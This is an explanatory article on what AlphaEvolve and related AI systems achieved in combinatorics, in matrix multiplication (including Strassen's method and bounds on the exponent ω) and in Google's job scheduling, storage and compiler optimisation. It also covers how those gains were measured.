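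In one case AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake by the researchers. They were studying an inequality about the roots of a polynomial and the roots of its derivative, and thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that violated the inequality for every other pair. It found none for some of those pairs, because the researchers had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots add up to zero. They then conjectured two stronger inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, proved both after they released the first version of the study.

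### From a construction to a proof

Running a program on many sizes does not prove that it works on all of them. Georgiev and colleagues went from such tests to a proof on a problem related to the cap set problem. The grid now has p values per coordinate, where p is a prime number. The goal is to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set of points that contains a full line in every direction.

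The work on the three-dimensional case had four steps. First, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that build Kakeya sets, and the evaluator averaged each program's scores over many large primes. Second, the researchers gave a promising program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which wrote a proof that the construction works and a formula for its size. Third, they compared the formula with the sizes the program produced for several primes. Finally, AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

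The result is a Kakeya set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With p = 5 this comes to 53 of the 125 points. The best previous bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified term that could grow in proportion to p. So the gain is real but small.

This chain of tools broke down in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof led to elliptic curves, a much deeper subject, and was too hard for AlphaProof to formalize. The researchers also had no exact formula to compare with the program's output, so they had to check the proof by hand. They found that AlphaEvolve's construction was close to one in an existing paper, which nobody had given AlphaEvolve.

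In other cases, AlphaEvolve's constructions were useful mainly as hints for the researchers. A Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid, in the set or not, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. AlphaEvolve built a promising one from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and some random choices, and got a better bound than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous record. On a problem about the entropy of pairs of random numbers, many of AlphaEvolve's solutions looked like bell curves, which led the researchers to a theorem covering a family of cases. Terence Tao, a mathematician who co-wrote the study, has written separate papers on both results.

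A construction can also be one step in a proof about something else. Georgiev and colleagues mention that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to obtain new hardness-of-approximation results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Such results show that even getting close to the best answer is hard. One concerns the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, and another concerns dividing the points of a graph into k groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Proofs of this kind often depend on a small finite structure with special properties, and a program can search for such a structure and check it.

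### Which records have fallen?

Several of AlphaEvolve's records did not last long. One of them concerns how many more differences than sums a pair of sets can have. Any finite set U of whole numbers that starts at 0 and meets a mild condition gives a lower bound of

1 + log(D/S) / log(2m + 1),

where D is the number of different differences, S is the number of different sums and m is the largest member of U. For example, the set {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (−3 to 3), which gives 1.079. Mathematicians had reached 1.14465 with much larger sets. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, and later one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584.

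By the time Georgiev and colleagues wrote up their study, two further papers had raised the bound to 1.173050 and then 1.173077. Both used mathematical methods close to those behind the record before AlphaEvolve. Their combined gain over AlphaEvolve was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's gain over that record. Perhaps AlphaEvolve's result prompted people to return to a problem where the older ideas could still make progress.

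Other AI systems beat the two records described earlier. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lowered the minimum overlap bound to 0.380876, an improvement about 17 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. AI agents on EinsteinArena, where they submit solutions and build on one another's intermediate results, raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) describes this result and reports its own new lower bounds in nineteen different dimensions.

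The percentages in this table show how much of the original gap between the lower and upper bounds each result closed.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, dimension 11 (higher is better) | 592 | 593 (0.4%) | 604 (4.3%) |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 (0.15%) | 0.380876 (2.6%) |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 (7%) | 1.173077 (15%) |

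These percentages are only a rough guide to progress, because the opposite bound may be far from the true value. The true kissing number in 11 dimensions could be 604, in which case no further improvement is possible.

AlphaEvolve has also regained a record after other researchers beat it. The problem, from analysis, is to determine how closely a certain kind of function can resemble a flat block. In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimization, which repeatedly adjusts a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient-based methods, added some tricks, and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

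Results on some of these problems depend mostly on computing time. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports 2.636 on the 26-circle packing problem, just above AlphaEvolve's first result. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains on this problem depend largely on how much computation people are willing to use, and that a brief new run of AlphaEvolve beat the records they knew of that had been set since its first result.

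Kissing number records can't be beaten by a fraction, because a new record has to fit at least one more ball. GigaEvo tried to beat the record of 840 in 12 dimensions and failed. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reached 841 with a new way of choosing where a numerical search starts. It also came very close to 842. Two balls don't overlap if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at most 0.5, and the worst pair in the 842-ball arrangement had a cosine of 0.5009.

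### How much is this worth to mathematics?

Davis, the main sceptic, called FunSearch's results moderately interesting in the 2024 review but said it could handle only a very limited range of problems. He ranked it among the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, partly because it gave its language model no information about what problem it was working on. Even a model with superhuman mathematical ability therefore could not have applied that ability to the problem.

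Davis had wondered whether FunSearch would work on anything beyond its first four problems, and in 2025 he wrote that the number and variety of AlphaEvolve's successes clearly settled the question. He still considered AlphaEvolve's range remarkably narrow and doubted that the new results mattered much. His example was the kissing number in 11 dimensions. The previous record of 592 came from a 26-page general study of symmetric arrangements, which gave the 11-dimensional case one paragraph. That approach seemed to Davis more interesting and more likely to be fruitful than AlphaEvolve's somewhat arbitrary 593. He also said repeatedly that he is not a mathematician and that experts would have to judge.

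Tao and his co-authors are more positive than Davis, but they agree with him on some points. They say that AlphaEvolve is good at finding "constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics", which nobody had found because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods.

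For them, much of the value is in the scale. Skutella, who set the previous record on a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, called his search "a cumbersome undertaking for both the author and his computer". AlphaEvolve raised that bound from 1.1 to 1.119, and the researchers' own work took hours instead of weeks. If a new problem takes so little work, mathematicians can try dozens at once and see where AlphaEvolve makes progress. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that bounds it fails to improve could be labelled "AlphaEvolve-hard", which would help others decide where to look for new ideas.

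Davis seems right about the kissing number so far. The 593-ball arrangement was a record for a while, but there is little sign that anyone learned much from it. His objection is weaker for the Nikodym sets and the inequality about polynomial roots, where the search led people to new theorems. These cases are a small minority of the 67 problems, and they needed mathematicians who could recognize what was interesting in the output.

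### Comparison with models that write proofs

In 2026, general reasoning models made progress on open problems using a different method, writing arguments in ordinary mathematical language. This lets them also work on questions that no single example can answer.

Erdős and Lovász asked one such question. Suppose every set in a collection has n elements and every two sets overlap, but no choice of n − 1 elements includes one from every set. How few sets can the collection have? An example gives only an upper bound on this minimum, while a lower bound has to hold for every such collection. *An Improved Lower Bound for the Erdős-Lovász Cover Number Problem* (2026) proves a better lower bound. According to its acknowledgements, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped discover the proof. Harmonic's system Aristotle helped formalize the main theorem in Lean. The formalization covers one part completely and the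 other on the assumption that an earlier theorem by Kahn is correct.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that largely settled Erdős Problem 539, a question about common factors. Take n different whole numbers, divide each one by the greatest common divisor it shares with each number in the set, and collect the different results, called cofactors. The question is how few cofactors there can be. There must be at least √n, because for any fixed number b in the set, the n ratios a/b are all different and each is a quotient of two cofactors, while k cofactors can produce at most k² quotients. The best published upper bound on the minimum was about n^(2/3). The agent proved an upper bound of n^(1/2) times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, which settles the exponent at 1/2 but leaves the size of that factor open.

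Evolutionary search might have found good sets of numbers for particular values of n here. But the exponent describes what happens as n grows without limit, and results for particular values can be an unreliable guide to that, as the sum-product problem shows. Someone would still have had to find the general pattern and prove that it continues.

Proofs are also hard to evolve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. A search can improve an arrangement of balls bit by bit by reducing the overlap between them. But a proof with a gap might need only one more line, or its whole approach might be unworkable.

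AlphaEvolve has sometimes done better than reasoning models. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. According to Georgiev and colleagues, reasoning models of the time, including Deep Think, could not find the best tiling. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for every grid whose side is a perfect square, which includes 2025. It could not prove that they were optimal, and its results were uneven on grids of other sizes, which the evaluator had never scored.

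## How much did it improve matrix multiplication?

AlphaEvolve has improved matrix multiplication twice. In 2025 it found methods that use fewer multiplications for 14 small matrix sizes, and in 2026 it helped lower the best upper bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices. Both gains were small, and a proof from OpenAI improved on the second within about two months.

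A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from one row of the first and one column of the second: multiply their numbers in pairs, then add the results. For two 2×2 matrices this takes eight multiplications and four additions:

```text
[a  b]   [e  f]   [ae + bg   af + bh]
[c  d] × [g  h] = [ce + dg   cf + dh]
```

For two n×n matrices, the same procedure takes n³ multiplications.

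### Strassen's seven multiplications

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could multiply 2×2 matrices with fewer than eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), he couldn't find a proof and eventually realized that seven are enough:

```text
p1 = (a + d)(e + h)      top left     = p1 + p4 - p5 + p7
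p2 = (c + d)e            top right    = p3 + p5
p3 = a(f - h)            bottom left  = p2 + p4
p4 = d(g - e)            bottom right = p1 - p2 + p3 + p6
p5 = (a + b)h
p6 = (c - a)(e + f)
p7 = (b - d)(g + h)
```

The top right entry, for example, is p3 + p5 = af − ah + ah + bh. The unwanted ah terms cancel, leaving af + bh.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is a poor choice when a to h are ordinary numbers. It saves work when they are large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more operations than adding them. The formulas still work for matrices because they always keep entries of the first matrix to the left of entries of the second, so the order of a product never has to change.

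To multiply two 4×4 matrices, a program can cut them into 2×2 blocks, apply Strassen's formulas to the blocks, and apply them again within each of the seven block products. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Matrices of size 1,024 can be halved ten times, which reduces the count from 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, or about 282 million. Each doubling of the size multiplies the count by 7 instead of 8, so for n × n matrices it grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

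The extra additions add work to every round, but they don't change this exponent. "The additions sort of disappear," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine. Each level down has seven times as many block problems, each with a quarter as many entries, so the number of additions per level grows by a factor of 7/4. Most of the additions therefore happen near the bottom, where their number is proportional to the number of multiplications.

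A saving at a small size therefore compounds when the method is used recursively. A 4×4 method with 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49 would need 48 times as many multiplications each time the matrix size quadruples, giving an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it would use about 255 million multiplications, about 10% fewer than Strassen's method.

### A method as a sum of simple terms

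Researchers search for such methods by splitting up a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. For 2×2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. Its three sides list the four entries of the first matrix (a to d), the four entries of the second (e to h), and the four entries of the result. A cell holds 1 if the product of its two matrix entries is one of the terms added to make its entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells hold 1, including the cell for a, f and "top right", because af is one of the terms in the top-right entry.

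A simple term is an array made from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, in which the cell at position (i, j, k) holds u_i × v_j × w_k. Each simple term corresponds to one multiplication. In Strassen's p3 = a(f − h), the first list is (1, 0, 0, 0), which picks out a, and the second is (0, 1, 0, −1), which gives f − h. The third is (0, 1, 0, 1), which adds the product to the top right and bottom right of the result. This term puts non-zero values in four cells, but only one of those cells is non-zero in the original array. The other six terms cancel the other three values, and all seven terms add up to exactly the original array.

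A tensor's rank is the smallest number of simple terms that can add up to it. The tensor for multiplying 4×4 matrices has 4,096 cells, and a computer can check a proposed 48-term method almost instantly by adding up the 48 terms in every cell. Finding a method is much harder. Novikov and colleagues point out that nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method has 23 terms.

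DeepMind had already built a specialized system for this problem, AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022. It treated the problem as a single-player game in which each move subtracts one simple term from the array, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned to play through reinforcement learning, playing many games and receiving rewards for better results. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the company couldn't extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

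### What AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the lists of numbers, rather than writing the lists directly. It started from a standard gradient-based optimizer, which fixes the number of terms, fills the lists with random values, and repeatedly adjusts those values to shrink the difference between the sum of the terms and the target array.

Such a program easily gets stuck, and it tends to end with values like 0.4997 that are close to a solution but not exact. In one example, AlphaEvolve made large changes to the program over 15 successive edits. It made the program add random noise to its adjustments and occasionally replace some of the values with random ones. It also added a penalty that pulls each value toward a whole number or a half and grows stronger during the run.

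The evaluator ran each optimizer on several matrix sizes, from many random starts. For each size, it returned the fewest terms the optimizer reached and the fraction of starts that reached that number. The fraction probably let the search favor better optimizers even when the record did not improve, since an optimizer that finds a 49-term method half the time is more promising than one that finds it once in a hundred tries. To rule out numerical error, the evaluator rounded every value to the nearest whole number or half, so only exactly correct methods counted.

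Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 sizes, including a cut from 49 to 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. (A complex number has the form x + yi, where i is the square root of −1.) Most of these results came from the simple starting program, but for some sizes it helped to start from a program that already contained the researchers' own ideas. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known methods, which use 23 and 93 multiplications.

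The savings range from 1.3% to 4.5% of the multiplications. The table shows five of the 14, with each method's exponent when used recursively. For a method that multiplies an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix in r multiplications, the exponent is 3 log r / log(mnp). The formula holds because rotating the three dimensions gives methods for n×p by p×m and p×m by m×n matrices that also use r multiplications. Applying all three in turn multiplies two mnp×mnp matrices in r³ multiplications.

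| Matrices | Multiplications before | AlphaEvolve | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.807 | 2.792 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.824 | 2.798 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 | 2.837 | 2.805 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.840 | 2.820 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 | 2.838 | 2.829 |

By this formula, only the first three of the 14 methods have a lower exponent than Strassen's. For multiplying large square matrices, Strassen's original formulas would be better than the other 11.

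### Was 48 new?

Two older results have lower counts than 48, so the claim needs careful wording.

The first is AlphaTensor's 4×4 method with 47 multiplications, which works only in arithmetic with two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted products cancel more easily there because adding a product to itself gives 0. With ordinary numbers, the sum would be twice the product, so the method would give wrong answers.

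The second goes back to Shmuel Winograd, who in 1968 used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

On the right, x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the result needs two new products, the rows need eight more in total, and the columns another eight, which makes 48 multiplications. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 for matrices of ordinary numbers.

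But multiplying out the right-hand side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. These products are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices, so the identity fails when the entries are blocks. Waksman's method has the same restriction. Neither method can be used recursively or corresponds to a splitting of the tensor, because both multiply entries of the same matrix together.

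AlphaEvolve found the first 4×4 method with fewer than 49 multiplications that both works for ordinary numbers and can be used recursively. Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote that other methods with fewer than 49 exist but cannot be applied recursively, though they don't name Waksman. Readers who cited Waksman's method against the result were right about its number of multiplications, but it solves an easier problem because it doesn't have to work recursively. The harder problem had been open for 56 years.

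Another objection, from Davis, is that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, depending on how many of its 48 multiplications are complex.

This objection held for only a few weeks. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one with 48 multiplications and only rational coefficients. They used a known kind of symmetry of the tensor, which turns one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2. That includes the real numbers but not two-element arithmetic, where 2 equals 0. For two-element arithmetic, AlphaTensor's method is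 still better, with 47 multiplications.

### Does it make computers faster?

The saving is too small to matter much in practice. One round of the 48-multiplication method replaces two rounds of Strassen's, which use 49 block products, so it saves at most one product in 49, or about 2%. Any extra additions would reduce that saving.

Even Strassen's formulas save work only when the matrices are large enough. Suppose a program applies them once, to blocks of size m, and multiplies the blocks in the ordinary way. It avoids one block product, which takes m³ multiplications and m³ − m² additions, but performs 14 extra block additions of m² operations each. It therefore uses fewer operations overall only when m is at least 8, which means matrices of size 16 or larger. On a real machine the matrices usually have to be much larger than that, because moving blocks in and out of memory also takes time.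 Many machine-learning chips have circuits that multiply small blocks in the ordinary way, so Strassen's formulas gain nothing at the smallest sizes.

Davis thinks the method might help in the rare cases where someone multiplies a huge number of complex-valued matrices at very high precision and multiplying individual numbers takes more time than everything else. Novikov and colleagues report no speed-up from it on an actual machine. AlphaEvolve also wrote faster matrix code for Google's chips (covered in a later section), but that speed-up came from better ways to divide up the ordinary computation.

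### The exponent for very large matrices

Theorists care about methods for small matrices mainly because of what they imply for very large ones. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows no faster than n^ω, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. It is at least 2 because the product has n² entries, and Strassen's method gives an upper bound of about 2.807.

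AlphaEvolve's exponent of 2.792 would have been a record before 1979. Most of this table comes from the history of upper bounds in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026).

| Year | Found by | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
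| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371160 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

Every improvement in the roughly 40 years before OpenAI's relied on the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. The method starts with a tensor that takes few operations to compute and combines a very large number of copies of it. The resulting array contains many matrix products, but they overlap and so cannot be used separately. Setting some variables to zero removes the overlaps and leaves independent matrix products.

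If those are N products of size s×s, and the whole array costs R multiplications, then ω is at most the number Ω for which N × s^Ω = R. Taking logarithms gives

Ω = (C − E) / M,

where C is the logarithm of the cost, E the logarithm of the number of products and M the logarithm of their size. Strassen's method is a tiny example. It gets one product of size 2 for seven multiplications, so C = log₂ 7, E = 0 and M = 1, and Ω is 2.807. Modern versions do better because they get an enormous number of products for the price.

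### From 2.371339 to 2.371177

The latest version of the laser method uses a large set of probabilities to describe which parts of the giant array to keep. Every valid set proves some upper bound on ω, so the problem is to find the set that gives the lowest bound. Alman and colleagues obtained their 2025 bound with about 25,000 adjustable numbers and a standard optimization package.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used the same theory. Google DeepMind led the team, which included three of the six people who had set the previous record. The team broke the array down one level further, which raised the number of adjustable values to nearly 7 million. The old software processed these values node by node in an irregular tree. The team added dummy nodes to turn the tree into a set of regular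 arrays, which a graphics processor (GPU) can handle in parallel. They then used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

This new hand-written optimizer lowered the bound by about 0.000097. The team then had AlphaEvolve rewrite it. Each candidate was a complete optimization program, which the evaluator ran for about five hours on one GPU and scored by the bound it reached. AlphaEvolve increased the total improvement to about 0.000162, so roughly 60% of the gain came from the hand-written optimizer and 40% from the evolutionary search.

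Five hours is a long time for one test. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take 5,000 GPU-hours.

It is also hard to tell how much of AlphaEvolve's 40% came from better code. As in most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, each program started from its parent's best solution, so later programs also benefited from the earlier computation. Dupont and colleagues don't report how the hand-written optimizer performs when run for the same total time. It might have made up part of the difference.

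Zadeh lowered the bound by another 0.000018 in October without AlphaEvolve. Zadeh kept the extra level of detail but used symmetries to reduce the problem to 212,820 adjustable numbers, and rescaled them so that the optimizer would also adjust those with very small effects. This improvement is a little over a quarter the size of AlphaEvolve's.

### Checking the bound in exact arithmetic

Gradient descent works with rounded decimals, so an improvement in the fourth decimal place could in principle be accumulated rounding error. Dupont and colleagues therefore treated the optimizer's output only as a suggestion and proved the bound separately.

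They first replaced every decimal with a nearby fraction, making sure the probabilities still met the theorem's conditions. A computer can add and multiply fractions without error. The formulas also contain logarithms, which generally cannot be written as fractions, so the team replaced each one with a fraction slightly too high or too low, whichever makes the bound worse. For example, log₂ 7 lies between 2.807354 and 2.807355, and the higher value is the safe choice because log₂ 7 appears in the cost. If the inequality holds with these less favorable values, it also holds with the true ones.

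Some quantities in the formulas have no exact expression. Each is the maximum entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) among all distributions that share certain totals. The formulas subtract this maximum, so overestimating it can only weaken the bound, and the team needed only a proven upper limit. They found a distribution y with the right totals, where the logarithms of its probabilities are within a small error ε of a particular form, and proved that the maximum is at most the entropy of y plus 2ε.

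Other people can use the list of fractions to repeat the check with their own programs. Zadeh released such a list with a checker that uses only Python's standard library and determines that bound to 22 decimal places.

### OpenAI's proof that ω is exactly 9/4

Dupont and colleagues wrote that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a bound of 2.258 almost immediately afterwards, in late September 2026, and one of 9/4, or 2.25, in early October.

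The step from an exponent of 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 0.121, roughly 750 times the August improvement of 0.000162 and nearly 30 times all the progress between 1990 and 2025. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, the August improvement would reduce the work by about 0.2%, while the step to 2.25 would reduce it by a factor of more than five.

The 13-page October proof starts with identities for multiplying polynomials and uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum. This theory studies functions, called spectral points, that assign a number to every tensor in a consistent way. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains that ω is at most 9/4 if every spectral point assigns at most 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, to the tensor for 2×2 matrices. Nobody knows whether mathematicians have found all the spectral points, so the proof has to cover any that might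 exist.

One new step in the proof deals with tensor blocks that share a variable. The laser method can keep at most one block from such a group. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the techniques in OpenAI's release, describes a construction that keeps them all but requires five times as much computation. This fixed factor becomes negligible for very large matrices, whereas the loss from discarding blocks was significant.

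The proof shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one. Rafael Pass soon gave an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). It multiplies block matrices of a fixed size in the style of Strassen, with an exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), published in late October, gives another explicit algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), by Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, gives a version of the proof for every field (any number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division).

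On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had doubted that, but was still astonished that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2. He writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that multiplication takes at least a constant times n² steps, which did not rule out ω = 2.

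The proof is by contradiction. A method with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem.

OpenAI used the proof assistant Lean to formalize the exponent for methods that add, subtract and multiply. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from 257,771 lines of Lean code and that two independent checking programs accepted it.

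Very little is public about how OpenAI's model found these proofs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, attributes the November paper to an unnamed internal model. The headline refers to the theorem about testing lists, which also gives a lower bound on the size of ordinary logic circuits that nobody had been able to prove. Faisal reports that OpenAI had not noticed the lower bound and that two outside researchers pointed it out after publication. Go Check Yourself names them as Or Zamir and Ryan Williams. If OpenAI did miss it, the model probably had little human guidance at that point. There is no sign that the model used evolutionary code search, which could not have proved the lower bound by itself.

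The new theorem changes little for actual computers. It describes how the work grows as matrices get ever larger, and the October proof gives no size at which its method would beat existing ones. The theorem also has little bearing on small matrices. Maier reports that the November paper proves that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for every n. For 4×4 matrices that minimum is 12, so the theorem does not settle whether AlphaEvolve's 48 can be improved.

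## What did it improve in data centres and chip design, and how were the gains measured?

Google uses some of AlphaEvolve's results in its data centres and chips, though the methods for small matrices save too little to matter on real machines. The best documented of the results in use is a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity. Google also reports gains in storage, compiled software, processor caches and circuit design. Outsiders can't check these gains as easily as they can check a set of 512 vectors, because most of the gains depend on Google's own machines and workloads.

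### Packing jobs into machines

Each job in a data centre needs processors and memory. Google's scheduling system, Borg, chooses a machine for each job. This is the bin packing problem again, except that each item has two sizes. A machine that runs out of either resource can't accept more jobs, so whatever remains of the other is stranded.

Suppose machine A has 5 processors and 64 GB of memory free, and machine B has 8 processors and 32 GB. A job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB would fit on either. If it goes to A, a second job that needs 4 processors and 40 GB won't fit on either machine, even though together they still have 9 processors and 80 GB free. A has only one processor left, and B has too little memory. If the first job goes to B instead, the second fits on A.

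AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg was already using and evolved a function that gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. For the job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB, four machines would score as follows.

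| Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 processors, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 processors, 144 GB |
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| 16 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.5 | −3.25 | 12 processors, 16 GB |
| 5 processors, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 processor, 48 GB |

The rule favours machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The sum m/c + c/m is 2 when c and m are equal and grows without limit as the larger becomes a greater multiple of the smaller. In the example with two machines, the rule sends the first job to B.

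The other two terms, c + m, give higher scores to machines with plenty of room, but they never add up to more than 2, so a bad mismatch outweighs them. A machine with 40 processors and 40 GB free scores −4.75, which is worse than the −4 scored by a machine with exactly 4 processors and 16 GB free.

Among well-matched machines, the rule picks the emptiest, whereas best fit would pick the fullest. The reason this works is not obvious, since spreading small jobs across machines could leave no room for big ones. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it might do worse in another company's data centres.

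### From the simulator to the fleet

Google could not test thousands of untried rules on live data centres, so it evaluated them in a simulator that used historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in its fleet. A rule could do well in this proxy evaluator by fitting peculiarities of those snapshots. Novikov and colleagues then tested the evolved rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule in production, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet.

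Measurements after the roll-out agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovered otherwise stranded computing resources equal to 0.7% of the fleet's total. Novikov and colleagues reported that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the last measurement was on the real system. But Novikov and colleagues don't describe how Google made that measurement or give a margin of error. The mix of jobs in a data centre changes constantly, so a comparison of the weeks before and after a roll-out could attribute to the rule an improvement that had another cause. Running the old and new rules on randomly chosen clusters at the same time would avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether Google did so.

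Borg first finds the machines that are available and have enough free capacity for a job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it could not place a job on a machine unable to run it. Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

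A placement rule cannot recover capacity that a job reserves but never uses. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports that users overestimate what their jobs need in more than 90% of cases, sometimes wasting up to 98% of what they request. Borg may have other ways to reclaim some of that capacity, but better estimates could plausibly save much more than 0.7%.

### Storage

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced write amplification by 20% in Spanner, a large Google database. Write amplification is the amount of data a system writes to storage divided by the amount it was asked to store.

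The ratio is above 1 because Spanner writes the same data more than once. It uses a log-structured merge-tree, which collects new data in memory and then writes it out as a sorted file. As these files pile up, a background process called compaction merges them into larger ones, and every merge writes the data again. If storing 1 GB eventually causes 10 GB of writing, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction would lower it to 8.

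AlphaEvolve changed the rules that guide compaction. Merging less often would be an easy way to reduce writing, but a search for one record might then have to look through more files, and outdated copies would take up space for longer. *Characterize LSM-tree Compaction Performance via On-Device LLM Inference* (2026) describes this trade-off between writing, reading and storage space. Novikov and colleagues report only the 20% reduction in writing, without giving the workload or method of measurement. That figure alone doesn't show whether the new rules are better overall, though they may well be.

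### Compilers

The same announcement credits AlphaEvolve with insights that reduced the storage footprint of software, meaning the size of compiled programs, by nearly 9%. The figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average reduction of 8.79%.

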